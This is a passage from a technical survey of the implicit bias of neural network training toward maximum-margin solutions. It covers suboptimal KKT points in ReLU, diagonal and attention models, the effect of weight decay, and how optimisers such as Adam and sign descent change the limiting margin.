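Their counterexample has four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), all labelled +1, and four neurons. Each neuron starts in the direction of one input and keeps that direction. The limit has a squared norm of 8. Turning all four neurons slightly in the same direction makes each active on a second input, so every input gets its output from two neurons. The incoming weight vectors can then be shorter without lowering any output. For example, changing the first neuron's incoming weights from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.9), and the others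 to match, reduces the squared norm to 7.28. The best arrangement places each neuron halfway between two inputs and has a squared norm of 4√2, about 5.66. Each neuron in the original limit is at a kink because its weighted input is zero on two of the examples, much like the point (1, ½) in problem (b).

Weight sharing causes failures even without kinks. A convolutional network applies the same weight vector w to several patches of the input. Vardi and colleagues use two patches, (4, 0.71) and (−4, 0.71), and weight their outputs by v_1 and v_2. If training starts at w = (0, 1) and v_1 = v_2, the contributions of 4 and −4 to the gradient of w cancel, and w never changes direction. The network uses only the small second coordinate and ends with a squared norm of 2. In the linear version, w = (1, 0) with opposite signs for v_1 and v_2 would use the large coordinate and, after rescaling, need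 a squared norm of only 0.35. As in the two-layer diagonal network, a random start almost surely breaks the symmetry in the linear version.

A weaker property than global optimality is that each layer maximises the margin given the others. Vardi and colleagues define this as a problem in which all layers but one stay fixed at their limiting values, and the remaining layer minimises its own norm subject to the same constraints. Linear networks solve this problem for every layer, so improving on their KKT points requires changing at least two layers at once. ReLU networks may not solve it. In the example with four inputs, turning the neurons changes only the first layer, so that layer is not even locally optimal when the others are fixed.

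Apart from the inactive neuron, most of these constructions specify the exact starting point, and Vardi and colleagues leave open how likely the other failures are under random initialisation. For the diagonal networks, the calculated probability of failure is zero with two layers and about 30% with three, although the two cases look alike.

### Suboptimal points for one-dimensional inputs

*Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to whether these failures depend on missing biases or contrived architectures. It studies an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with hidden biases and a single number as input. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off.

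Drabik and colleagues use a dataset with inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and alternating labels, starting with +1. The optimal function takes the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 at these inputs and bends only at −1 and 1. Its objective value, half the squared norm excluding biases, is 6. They construct a four-neuron network that fits the same values and is a KKT point, but has an objective value of 11. Two of its neurons have their kinks at or beyond the outermost inputs, so on the data they add only a straight line with a slope of −5, which accounts for the extra 5 in the objective. Moving these kinks further out does not change the objective value, so there is a plateau of such points. Drabik and colleagues report that the points on this plateau are local optima and that the construction still works after small changes to the inputs. A second plateau of suboptimal KKT points has an objective value of 7.

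Lyu and Li's theorem applies to this network if the norm includes the hidden biases. Only one point of the first plateau, the one with its outer kinks at −2 and 2, is then still a KKT point, and it is a strict local optimum. The paper's formulas give it an objective value of 19.7, compared with a global minimum of 8.5.

The max-margin problem has bad local optima even on four points on a line. It is not known whether gradient flow on the unpenalised loss ends at one of them from a typical start. Drabik and colleagues suggest testing this against their exact solution, but warn that this would be difficult because the parameter direction converges so slowly.

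### Whether a penalty on the weights would help

All these failures concern training without regularisation. The missing penalty may be the cause, since the regularisation path leads to the maximum margin in any homogeneous network. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this result about the path by extending earlier work by Rosset and co-authors on linear models.

For the exponential loss ℒ, let θ_λ be a global minimiser of ℒ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², with length ρ and normalised margin γ, and let γ* be the largest normalised margin of any direction.

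1. Some parameters have a loss as close to zero as we like, and their penalty becomes negligible once λ is small enough. So the loss of θ_λ goes to zero as λ does, and ρ goes to infinity.
2. The best direction, scaled to the same length ρ, has the same penalty as θ_λ. Since θ_λ is a global minimiser, its loss cannot be higher. Hence exp(−γρ^L) ≤ ℒ(θ_λ) ≤ N exp(−γ*ρ^L).
3. Taking logarithms gives γ ≥ γ* − (log N)/ρ^L, so γ approaches γ*.

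Line 2 compares θ_λ with parameters that may be far away and may use entirely different neurons. By definition, a global minimiser has a penalised loss no higher than that of any other parameters, but a stationary point at which gradient descent stops may have a higher loss than some of them. For linear classifiers, the penalised loss is convex and has only one stationary point, which is the global minimiser.

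The three small examples show what happens when gradient flow itself includes the penalty, which practitioners call weight decay.

Weight decay shrinks w_2 without changing its direction, so the inactive neuron 2 still outputs zero on both examples and neuron 1 still has to fit them alone. With λ = 0.001 and the exponential loss, the penalised loss settles at 0.0289, although using one neuron per example would give 0.0154. As λ shrinks, the rescaled weights approach the same suboptimal KKT point.

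Weight decay greatly helps the two-layer diagonal network. It shrinks r and s at the same relative rate, so the ratio s/r still grows at the rate exp(−q). This rate would otherwise fall toward zero with the loss, but weight decay prevents the loss from reaching zero and keeps the rate at or above λ/2. From the starting point (r, s) = (1, 0.1) with λ = 0.001, s becomes ten times as large as r within about 9,200 units of time. Without weight decay, s would need about 10¹²⁷ units just to equal r.

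The three-layer diagonal network has the same dividing line because the decay terms again cancel in the ratio, which moves towards the first coordinate whenever r is more than twice s. If the penalty is small enough that the weights do not collapse to zero, the run from (1, 0.4) still ends at the worse coordinate.

A small penalty can therefore help training escape an unstable KKT point faster, but it cannot reactivate an inactive neuron or remove a local optimum. The general guarantee for weakly penalised training is also no stronger than the one without a penalty. For one-dimensional inputs, Drabik and colleagues prove that, as the penalty vanishes, stationary points of the penalised logistic loss, rescaled to a margin of 1, can only converge to KKT points of the max-margin problem.

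Their experiments suggest that the bad stationary points matter in practice. They generated random one-dimensional datasets with 4 to 12 class boundaries and trained networks of various widths with Adam and a small penalty, for 20 million full-batch steps per run. Their theory reduces finding the global minimum to a convex problem, so they could compute the minimum separately and measure how far above it each run ended. For plain two-layer networks, the best of the 60 runs in each setting reached the minimum, but the average run typically remained well above it. Networks with an added linear connection from input to output, which the theory predicts have no such bad points, consistently came close to the minimum. The comparison includes only runs that classified all the training data correctly, so failures to fit the data do not explain the gap. These results cover only penalised training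 with Adam on one-dimensional problems, and gradient descent without a penalty might select different KKT points.

Wei and colleagues prove that gradient descent with added noise finds the global minimum of the penalised loss in a polynomial number of steps when the network has two layers and infinitely many hidden neurons. The theorem requires the neurons' outputs to be differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks, and it does not cover networks of finite width.

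## Conditions that make the limit a local or global optimum

In the two-layer networks that fail, training left out a neuron or an input coordinate that could have produced the same outputs with smaller weights. For some kinds of network, this cannot happen. Other positive results depend on very wide networks, special training data or small initial weights. Some guarantee the largest margin only in parameter space, and the function the network computes can still have a smaller margin than the SVM solution.

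### Linear networks

A linear network has no activation function, so it computes a linear classifier β·x. Vardi and colleagues prove that gradient flow on a fully connected linear network of any depth converges in direction to a global optimum of the max-margin problem in parameter space, if the loss gets low enough. Ji and Telgarsky had already shown that β converges in direction to the SVM solution, but their result concerns only the function the network computes, not the margin in parameter space.

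The optimum is easy to describe. With L layers, β is the product of the weight matrices, so its length is at most the product of their norms (the norm of a matrix being the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

‖θ‖² ≥ L ‖β‖^(2/L)

Every feasible β has norm at least ‖ŵ‖, where ŵ is the SVM solution, so no feasible L-layer network has a squared norm below L‖ŵ‖^(2/L). A network attains this bound if β = ŵ, all layers have equal norms, and each layer has rank one, with its output along the single input direction that the next layer uses. Vardi and colleagues show that gradient flow approaches this arrangement. For the two points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), ‖ŵ‖ is 0.71, so the smallest squared norm is 1.41 with two layers and 2.38 with three.

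For two layers, they also prove a result that allows missing connections, though not shared weights. Let w_j be the incoming weights of hidden neuron j, v_j its outgoing weight, and u_j = v_j w_j. The network's output is (u_1 + … + u_k)·x. Neuron j adds v_j² + ‖w_j‖² to the squared norm, which is at least 2‖u_j‖, with equality when |v_j| = ‖w_j‖. The max-margin problem therefore has the same minimum as

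minimise ‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_k‖ subject to y_n (u_1 + … + u_k)·x_n ≥ 1 for every n

This problem is convex, and it stays convex when connections are missing, because missing connections only fix some entries of the u_j at zero. A KKT point of the original problem translates as follows.

1. Let s_j = λ_1 y_1 x_1 + … + λ_N y_N x_N, keeping only the input coordinates connected to neuron j. Stationarity gives w_j = v_j s_j and v_j = w_j·s_j.
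2. Hence v_j² and ‖w_j‖² both equal v_j w_j·s_j. If they are not zero, s_j = w_j/v_j = u_j/‖u_j‖, which is the stationarity condition of the convex problem. In particular, s_j has length 1.
3. If neuron j has zero weights, the equations in line 1 hold for any s_j. The convex problem also requires s_j to have length at most 1, because otherwise a small u_j along s_j would pay for itself.

So if no neuron vanishes in the limit, the KKT point is a global optimum. The two-layer diagonal network that ended at (1, 0) on the training example (1, 2) violates line 3 because the multiplier is 1 and s for the unused second neuron is 2. The assumption is unnecessary for fully connected networks because all their neurons have the same s and at least one neuron is not zero, so s has length 1.

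The assumption is often unrealistic for diagonal networks. For these networks, the convex problem minimises the L1 norm of β, and if the inputs have more coordinates than there are training examples, the best β has some zero entries for almost every dataset. The corresponding neurons must be zero at the optimum, so the theorem cannot apply, and one would have to check the condition in line 3 instead.

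In a diagonal network with L layers, the smallest squared norm that produces a given β is L times the sum of |β_i|^(2/L). This function of β is convex for L = 2 but not for L = 3, where the exponent is ⅔. The three-layer network with the training example (1, 2) can therefore have a local optimum that is not global.

### ReLU networks and a test for global optimality

For a two-layer ReLU network without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues prove that the limit is a local optimum if no hidden neuron receives an input of exactly zero on any training example. Small parameter changes then cannot switch a neuron on or off for any example. Near the limit, the network behaves like a linear one in which each neuron receives only the examples that activate it, and line 2 above applies with s_j summed over those examples.

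The condition excludes neurons that are inactive on all the data, because their inputs are zero in the rescaled limit. It guarantees only a local optimum, because a different pattern of active neurons may need smaller weights.

A short duality argument gives a test for global optimality. At a KKT point with multipliers λ_n, define the gain of a direction w of length 1 as

G(w) = |λ_1 y_1 max{0, w·x_1} + … + λ_N y_N max{0, w·x_N}|

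If no direction has a gain above 1, the KKT point θ is a global optimum. Comparing θ with any other feasible network θ′ shows this.

1. Every signed output of θ′ is at least 1, so λ_1 + … + λ_N is at most the sum of λ_n q_n(θ′).
2. A neuron of θ′ with weights w and v contributes at most |v|‖w‖ to that sum, because no gain exceeds 1. This is at most ½(v² + ‖w‖²), so the whole sum is at most ½‖θ′‖².
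3. By Euler's theorem with L = 2, the multipliers at θ add up to ½‖θ‖². Hence ‖θ‖ ≤ ‖θ′‖.

In the example with an inactive neuron, the inputs are (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼) and both multipliers are 2. The direction of the first input has a gain of 2.06, which is above 1, so the KKT point fails the test. In the network with one neuron per example, the multipliers are 0.97 and no direction has a gain above 1.

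The test is hard in high dimensions because the gain depends on which examples a direction activates. If we give every possible set of active examples its own vectors u, the max-margin problem for a sufficiently wide network becomes convex, but the number of sets can be very large. For 100 examples in general position, there are about 4 trillion sets in ten dimensions, compared with 200 for one-dimensional inputs with a hidden bias.

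### Very wide networks

The gain also suggests why width helps. Late in training, the gradient coefficients exp(−q_n) are nearly proportional to the multipliers. The neurons that make up the limit have a gain of 1, so a tiny neuron whose direction has a gain of 2 grows about twice as fast relative to its size and eventually catches up. The second coordinate of the two-layer diagonal network did this from any non-zero start. A suboptimal limit can therefore persist if no neuron points in a direction with a gain above 1, whereas an infinitely wide network can start with neurons in every direction.

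According to *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), Chizat and Bach proved in 2020 that gradient flow with an exponential-tailed loss converges to the global maximum margin on an infinitely wide two-layer network with squared ReLU activations. The function that the network computes has the largest margin relative to the variation norm, which roughly measures the total size of the neurons needed to build a function (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022, *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*).

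Ji and Telgarsky extended the proof to finite networks, but their proof requires the width to grow exponentially with the input dimension so that the initial neurons cover all directions. In two dimensions, a random direction has a one in six chance of lying within 30 degrees of a given one. In ten dimensions, the chance is about 1 in 3,500. A small image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the theorem does not cover any network that people could train on images. Such networks may still reach the optimum, since they may not need neurons in every direction.

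### Symmetric data

Lyu and colleagues prove global optimality at ordinary widths by restricting the data. They study two-layer networks with a leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max{z, αz} for some α between 0 and 1. A leaky ReLU has a nonzero gradient even when its input is negative, so no neuron becomes permanently inactive. The training data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every x labelled +1 the dataset also contains −x labelled −1.

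On such data, the maximum-margin network computes a linear function. To any network f, we can add a copy with the signs of all its weights reversed, then divide every weight by √2. The norm stays the same, and the output becomes ½(f(x) − f(−x)). Each new signed output is the average of two old ones, so the smallest cannot fall. The new function is linear because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z, and two neurons can compute it without increasing the norm. Lyu and colleagues also show that every global optimum computes, up to scale, the SVM solution, which is the maximum-margin linear classifier.

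Symmetric datasets can still have suboptimal KKT points with curved decision boundaries, so the proof has to follow training from the start. The initial weights are independent Gaussian draws, multiplied by a small enough factor. While all outputs are close to zero, every example has the same weight in the gradient, and each neuron obeys

dw/dt = c a μ and da/dt = c μ·w

where a is its output weight, μ is the unit vector along the average of y_n x_n, and c is a positive constant. The sum a + μ·w grows exponentially, and the rest of the neuron's weights do not grow. Each neuron therefore turns towards μ or −μ, depending on the sign of that sum at the start. If both signs occur, the network soon behaves like one with two neurons, which converges to the global optimum.

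The theorem guarantees success unless all m neurons have the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(−(m−1)). The guaranteed success rate is therefore 50% with two neurons and 99.8% with ten. The initial weights must be small, but the theorem does not specify how small. It also assumes that the kinks do not let gradient flow branch from certain starting points.

Lyu and colleagues analyse the last phase of training for homogeneous networks in general. They prove that if the weights are large enough and their direction is close enough to a local optimum of the margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin as that optimum. This holds for bad local optima as well as good ones, so training that gets close to a bad one stays near it.

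The result for symmetric data is also fragile. Take any linearly separable dataset whose SVM direction is the unit vector w*, and let w⊥ be a unit vector perpendicular to it. Lyu and colleagues add three examples, all labelled +1:

H w*, ε w* + K w⊥ and ε w* − K w⊥

with H and K large and ε small. The first example dominates the early gradient and turns the neurons towards w* or −w*. The average of the other two is ε w*, so no linear classifier has a margin above ε. A nonlinear network could do much better by giving these two examples separate neurons, much as in the case of (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). Yet with probability 1 − 2^(−m), gradient flow from small enough weights converges to a network with a linear boundary and a suboptimal margin.

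Extra neurons do not help in this construction because they all line up with w* before the network learns anything else. This does not contradict the infinite-width theorem, because Chizat and Bach let the number of neurons go to infinity, whereas this construction fixes the width first and then makes the initial weights small enough for that network. Small initial weights can therefore help or hurt, depending on the direction of the early gradient.

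### Nearly orthogonal data

Frei and colleagues also use two-layer leaky ReLU networks, but train only the first layer and fix the output weights at ±1/√m. They assume the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. If all N inputs have the same length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be at most α³/(3N) in absolute value. With α = ½ and 100 examples, this bound is 1/2,400. Random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so d would have to exceed 5 million for even a typical pair to meet the bound.

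Under these assumptions, the max-margin problem has only one KKT point, which is the global optimum. Frei and colleagues also prove that the loss always falls below the threshold that Lyu and Li's theorem requires, so gradient flow reaches this optimum from any starting point. At this optimum, every training example is a support vector, all neurons with positive output weights are identical, and so are all neurons with negative output weights.

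The network has a linear decision boundary, but this may not be the SVM boundary. Frei and colleagues prove that its margin is at least (κ + α)/2 times the largest possible, where κ is the square root of the ratio between the smaller and the larger of the two groups of neurons. With equal groups and α = ½, that guarantees at least 75% of the SVM margin. If one group is four times as large as the other, the guarantee falls to 50%. The margin can fall short even when optimisation succeeds, because with a fixed second layer the smallest parameter norm does not always correspond to the largest margin of the resulting linear classifier.

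### Orthogonally separable data and neural collapse

Data are orthogonally separable if inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have negative ones. Phuong and Lampert analysed two-layer ReLU networks on such data in 2021. According to Lyu and colleagues, every KKT point in that setting has the globally largest margin.

Work on this kind of data has since led to a proof of neural collapse, a pattern researchers have observed in the last layer of classifiers that keep training after they fit their training data perfectly. In this pattern, each class's features shrink to a single point, the class averages spread as far apart as possible, and each class's output weights line up with its average.

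*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2022) treats the last-layer features as free parameters. The resulting model is equivalent to a fully connected two-layer linear network with one output per class and a separate input coordinate for each training example. With K classes and n examples in each, the normalised margin is at most 1/(2(K − 1)√n), and only neural collapse attains this maximum.

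Because the model has several outputs, its KKT points are not all optimal. With four classes and one training example in each, for instance, features that form two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors give a KKT point with a normalised margin of 0.125, compared with 0.167 for neural collapse. But Ji and colleagues prove that every suboptimal KKT point is a saddle, from which some small changes lower the loss without increasing the norm. Gradient descent can therefore avoid these points. This result does not depend on the training inputs, because the features can take any values.

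*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves a version of neural collapse for a two-layer ReLU network with actual inputs. The proof assumes orthogonally separable data and small initial weights, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal in norm. With two classes, training goes through three stages.

1. While the weights are small, each neuron either becomes inactive on all examples or turns towards the average input of the class that matches the sign of its output weight.
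2. From then on, each remaining neuron is active on one class only. The network splits into two linear networks, each trained on a single class.
3. Each linear network converges to the direction that maximises the smallest inner product with the inputs of its class.

If this smallest inner product is γ_k for class k, the weights of that class end up proportional to 1/√γ_k, so both classes have the same smallest signed output. Inactive neurons do not matter here because each class needs only one direction.

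The resulting collapse is weaker than in the model with free features. Features from the same class share a direction but can differ in length. The two class averages are perpendicular rather than opposite because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. In their experiments, Min and colleagues find that simple real data are approximately orthogonally separable and give features that match the theorem.

For two classes, random initial directions meet the remaining conditions with high probability. With more classes, the theorem requires every neuron to start well aligned with one class and the data to be more tightly clustered. For ten classes and inputs of equal length, the cosine between any two inputs from the same class must be above about 0.73. Min and colleagues believe this extra condition is an artefact of the proof.

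### Attention and the choice of tokens

An attention layer takes a sequence of tokens, which are vectors representing pieces of the input such as words or patches of an image, and outputs a weighted average of them. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when gradient descent trains the attention weights but the linear classifier v on top stays fixed. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to a layer that weights token x_t in proportion to exp(x_t·Wz), where z is a query vector and W is a trainable matrix.

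The score of a token is y v·x_t, the signed output that the model would have if it used that token alone. The actual signed output is an average of scores, so it is highest when the best token has all the weight. That requires an infinite W. As in logistic regression, W can therefore grow without limit while its direction converges. If training selects the best token x_best in every input, the limiting direction solves

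minimise ‖W‖ subject to (x_best − x_t)·Wz ≥ 1 for every other token t in every input

For attention, the maximum-margin problem is an SVM that separates tokens rather than classes. It is convex once the selected tokens are fixed, but gradient descent may select the wrong ones.

A model with one parameter p shows how. Suppose a single input has three tokens with scores 1, 0 and 0.5, and their attention weights are proportional to exp(−p), 1 and exp(p). The signed output is

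(exp(−p) + 0.5 exp(p)) / (exp(−p) + 1 + exp(p))

It has its lowest value at p = log(1 + √3), about 1.005. Gradient flow from any start below that point sends p to minus infinity and selects the first token. Gradient flow from any start above it sends p to plus infinity and selects the third token, which has half the first token's score. The logistic loss tends to 0.31 in the first case and 0.47 in the second, so this failure is visible in the training loss, unlike a poor margin in a homogeneous network.

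The third token is locally optimal in this example. In general, a selection of tokens is locally optimal if each selected token has a higher score than the tokens whose SVM constraints hold with equality. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the SVM direction of a locally optimal selection if it starts close enough to that direction with large enough weights. The regularisation path, by contrast, always leads to the best tokens when each input has a single best token.

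Tarzanagh and colleagues prove global convergence from any starting point only for a single input in which all tokens except the best have equal scores. In the example above, changing the third score to 0 makes the output fall steadily as p increases, so every run selects the first token. For several inputs, their proof requires that the first step from W = 0 rank the best token above all others in every input, and that later steps preserve this ranking by some fixed margin.

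They also ran gradient descent on 500 random problems for each dimension d, with five inputs of five tokens per problem, and recorded whether W converged to the globally optimal direction, another locally optimal one, or neither. The share of globally optimal runs approached 100% as d increased. In further experiments, when the best tokens were hard to separate from the rest, gradient descent tended to select other tokens with a larger SVM margin.

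High dimensions help in two ways. For almost every dataset, every combination of tokens can be selected by some W if d is at least the number of inputs and at least one less than the number of tokens per input. More dimensions also make it more likely that every token is a support vector, in which case the loss has no stationary points. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent finds the global direction if, in addition, no other selection is locally optimal. Their experiments are consistent with this, but it remains unproven.

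Transformers usually train W as the product of the key and query matrices. Minimising the squared norms of these two factors amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values. The problem is then non-convex even for fixed tokens, although gradient descent approached its global solution in experiments. *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) cites a later proof by Sheen and co-authors that gradient flow minimises the nuclear norm under certain conditions, and a proof by Vasudeva and co-authors of global convergence when W is trained directly and the tokens are nearly orthogonal.

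These theorems cover one attention layer with a single head and a fixed classifier. When the attention weights and classifier are trained together, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence to the two corresponding SVM solutions only along the regularisation path, and leave gradient descent as an open problem.

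## How the choice of optimiser changes the margin

The theorems for gradient descent concern a margin normalised by the Euclidean norm. This norm comes from the algorithm, not from the loss. Practitioners train most large networks with Adam or, more recently, Muon, and these optimisers can change both the norm and the limiting direction.

### Steepest descent in a general norm

A small step u changes the loss by about ∇ℒ·u. Steepest descent takes the step of a given length that lowers the loss most, and the best step depends on how we measure length.

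- With the Euclidean norm, the best step is along −∇ℒ, which gives gradient descent.
- With the L1 norm, the best step changes only the coordinate with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent.
- With the maximum norm (the largest absolute value of any coordinate), every coordinate can move by the full amount, so they all move equally far, each in its own downhill direction. This is sign descent.

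Take a linear classifier and the single training point (1, 2) with label +1. The negative gradient is always a positive multiple of (1, 2). Starting from the origin, gradient descent therefore moves along (1, 2), sign descent along (1, 1) and coordinate descent along (0, 1). Each norm also has its own max-margin problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to w_1 + 2w_2 ≥ 1

The solution is (1/5, 2/5) for the Euclidean norm, (1/3, 1/3) for the maximum norm and (0, 1/2) for the L1 norm, which are the same three directions.

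| Direction | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The maximum-margin solution is always unique for the Euclidean norm, but may not be for other norms. For the training point (1, 0), every vector (1, c) with c between −1 and 1 has the largest possible max-norm margin, so the margin alone does not determine the classifier.

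Gunasekar and co-authors proved in 2018 that steepest descent on linear models maximises the margin in its own norm. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extend this to homogeneous networks, with KKT points in place of optima. Under the same assumptions as the Euclidean theorem for gradient flow, every limit point of the direction is a KKT point of the max-margin problem in the norm that defines the algorithm. The version published in 2025 proved this only for norms whose square is smooth, which left out sign descent and coordinate descent. The current version covers every norm. (Tsilivis and colleagues name margins after the dual norm, so their "ℓ1 margin" is the max-norm margin here.)

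The smoothed margin log(1/ℒ)/‖θ‖^L still never falls, but we cannot prove this by splitting the velocity into perpendicular parts, because Pythagoras' theorem requires the Euclidean norm. In steepest flow, the speed s = ‖dθ/dt‖ equals the dual norm of the gradient, which is the largest value of ∇ℒ·u over all u with ‖u‖ = 1.

1. The loss falls at the rate s².
2. Euler's identity makes −∇ℒ·θ at least L ℒ log(1/ℒ), and the definition of the dual norm makes it at most s‖θ‖. Hence ℒ log(1/ℒ) ≤ s‖θ‖/L.
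3. So log log(1/ℒ) grows at a rate of at least Ls/‖θ‖, while L log ‖θ‖ grows at a rate of at most Ls/‖θ‖. Their difference is the logarithm of the smoothed margin.

Even when an optimiser favours a margin in a different norm, training can still end at a KKT point that is not a global optimum. In the earlier two-neuron ReLU network with training inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), one neuron is active on both examples and the other on neither. Sign descent does not update the inactive neuron, because its gradient is zero, and ends with w_1 = (0, 1) and v_1 = 1 up to scale. This solution has a max-norm margin of ¼, whereas two neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and output weights of 1 achieve 1.25, five times as much.

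### Adam and its stability constant

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. It changes the parameter by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small stability constant that prevents division by zero, usually 10⁻⁸. Two numbers β_1 and β_2 determine how slowly the averages forget, with common values of 0.9 and 0.999.

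Soudry and colleagues found in a small numerical example that Adam did not approach the Euclidean SVM solution. A possible reason appears when we train on the single point (1, 2). Every gradient is a multiple of (1, 2), so Adam's running average of gradients, m, and the square root of its running average of squared gradients, √v, are too. With ε = 0, their ratio is the same in both coordinates. Starting from the origin, every step is therefore along (1, 1), as in sign descent, rather than along the SVM direction (1, 2).

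Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove that for linear classifiers in general, Adam's max-norm margin converges to its maximum. They assume full-batch training with the logistic or exponential loss, ε = 0, β_1 ≤ β_2, an initial gradient with no zero coordinate, and a learning rate that decreases to zero slowly enough for its sum to be infinite. With a learning rate of t^(−a), their bound on the remaining gap is best near a = 2/3, where it shrinks roughly like t^(−1/3). The corresponding gap for gradient descent with a fixed step size shrinks only like 1/log t.

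Wang and co-authors had earlier proved that Adam with positive ε converges to the Euclidean solution instead. The two results are compatible because, as the loss goes to zero, √v eventually becomes much smaller than any fixed ε, and the update becomes m/ε, which is gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and colleagues leave ε out because training rarely continues until √v is that small.

We can calculate the whole transition for the point (1, 2). Suppose that ε = 10⁻⁸ and, to keep the equations simple, that Adam has no memory (β_1 = β_2 = 0) and takes infinitely small steps. With the exponential loss, training from the origin goes as follows.

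| Training loss | Sum of learning rates | Weights | w_2/w_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 | (4.6, 4.6) | 1.00 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.4 | (6.1, 6.2) | 1.02 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2,000 | (8.0, 9.8) | 1.23 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | (11.7, 17.2) | 1.47 |

The ratio is 1 for the max-norm solution and 2 for the Euclidean one. At a learning rate of 0.001, reaching the second row takes about 6,400 steps, and reaching the last takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. By the time Adam starts to behave like gradient descent, it has built up a long weight vector in the max-norm direction, and the vector's length then grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

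*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* proves that this separation of time scales is general. For learning rates proportional to t^(−a) with a between 1/3 and 1, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order (log(1/ε))^(1/(1−a)). The classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin at that point. If no classifier maximises both margins, reaching a fixed Euclidean margin larger than that of every max-norm maximiser takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε. For a = 1, the number of steps before the updates become gradient-like grows like a power of 1/ε, and the number needed to reach the larger Euclidean margin grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

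The paper's experiments use eight synthetic datasets of 64 examples in 128 dimensions, with a = ½. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, Adam's update at one point differed from a scaled gradient by only about 6%, but 83% of the gap between the best Euclidean margin and the Euclidean margin of the max-norm solutions remained.

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same two phases in a two-layer network trained on a pair of MNIST digits. With Adam's default settings, the max-norm margin first increased, then fell while the Euclidean margin slowly rose. The second phase appeared only at losses below 10⁻⁷, long after training and test accuracy had stopped changing. The theory with ε = 0 is therefore usually more relevant to ordinary training runs, although no real implementation reaches the limit it describes.

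### Adam with one example at a time

On linear classifiers, stochastic gradient descent has the same limiting direction as full-batch gradient descent at any batch size, but Adam's limiting direction can depend on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with ε = 0, processing one example per step in a fixed cyclic order.

Full-batch Adam and Adam with one example per step behave differently because of v, the running average of squared gradients. Full-batch Adam averages the gradients over the examples and then squares the result. With one example per step, Adam squares each example's gradient first, so gradients of opposite sign, which can cancel in the full gradient, all add to v. When β_2 is close to 1, a pass through the data one example at a time therefore moves the weights roughly in proportion to the full gradient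 divided by the root of the summed squares, which is no longer a vector of signs.

The clearest case is a dataset in which all coordinates of each example have the same absolute value. Baek and colleagues use

(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4)

all labelled +1. Each example's squared gradient is the same in every coordinate, so dividing by √v rescales the steps without favouring any coordinate. Adam then behaves like gradient descent with bounded, changing weights on the examples. Baek and colleagues prove that it converges to the Euclidean solution, assuming that β_1 ≤ β_2, the loss goes to zero and the learning rate is (t + 2)^(−a) with a above 2/3 and at most 1.

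For these four points, the Euclidean solution is (19, 13, 11, 5)/48. The max-norm solutions are (⅓, ⅓, c, ⅓ − c) with c between 7/24 and ⅓. Full-batch Adam approaches a max-norm solution, so changing only the batch size changes the classifier.

On general data, Adam's limit may be neither the max-norm nor the Euclidean solution. In an experiment with 10 Gaussian points in 50 dimensions, full-batch Adam approached the max-norm solution, while the versions with one example per step converged to a different direction, closer to the Euclidean solution. For β_2 close to 1, Baek and colleagues describe the limit of a simplified algorithm as the solution of a margin problem whose norm depends on the data, provided that the weights and updates converge in direction. They also prove that Signum (sign descent with momentum) keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if the momentum parameter is close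 enough to 1, so sign descent does not reliably predict what Adam does with small batches.

### Learning-rate schedules and frozen averages

For networks, the learning-rate schedule matters too. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Adam with ε = 0 reaches KKT points of the max-norm problem if the learning rate decays faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the degree of homogeneity. For a three-layer network, this threshold is t^(−2/3). The theorem also assumes that the model is smooth and that the parameters converge to a direction with a positive margin.

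*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) gives a different result for constant and slowly decaying learning rates, which are more common in practice. The result is for a continuous-time version of full-batch Adam with ε = 0, β_1 ≤ β_2 and a learning rate proportional to t^α. It assumes that the loss goes to zero and that the normalised margin stays above some positive number.

| Exponent α | Range for L = 3 | What the limiting direction satisfies |
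|---|---|---|
| below 1/L − 1 | below −0.67 | KKT conditions of the max-norm problem, for smooth models whose direction converges |
| from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − ½ | −0.67 to −0.17 | the same, if the gradient's direction converges and no coordinate of its limit is zero |
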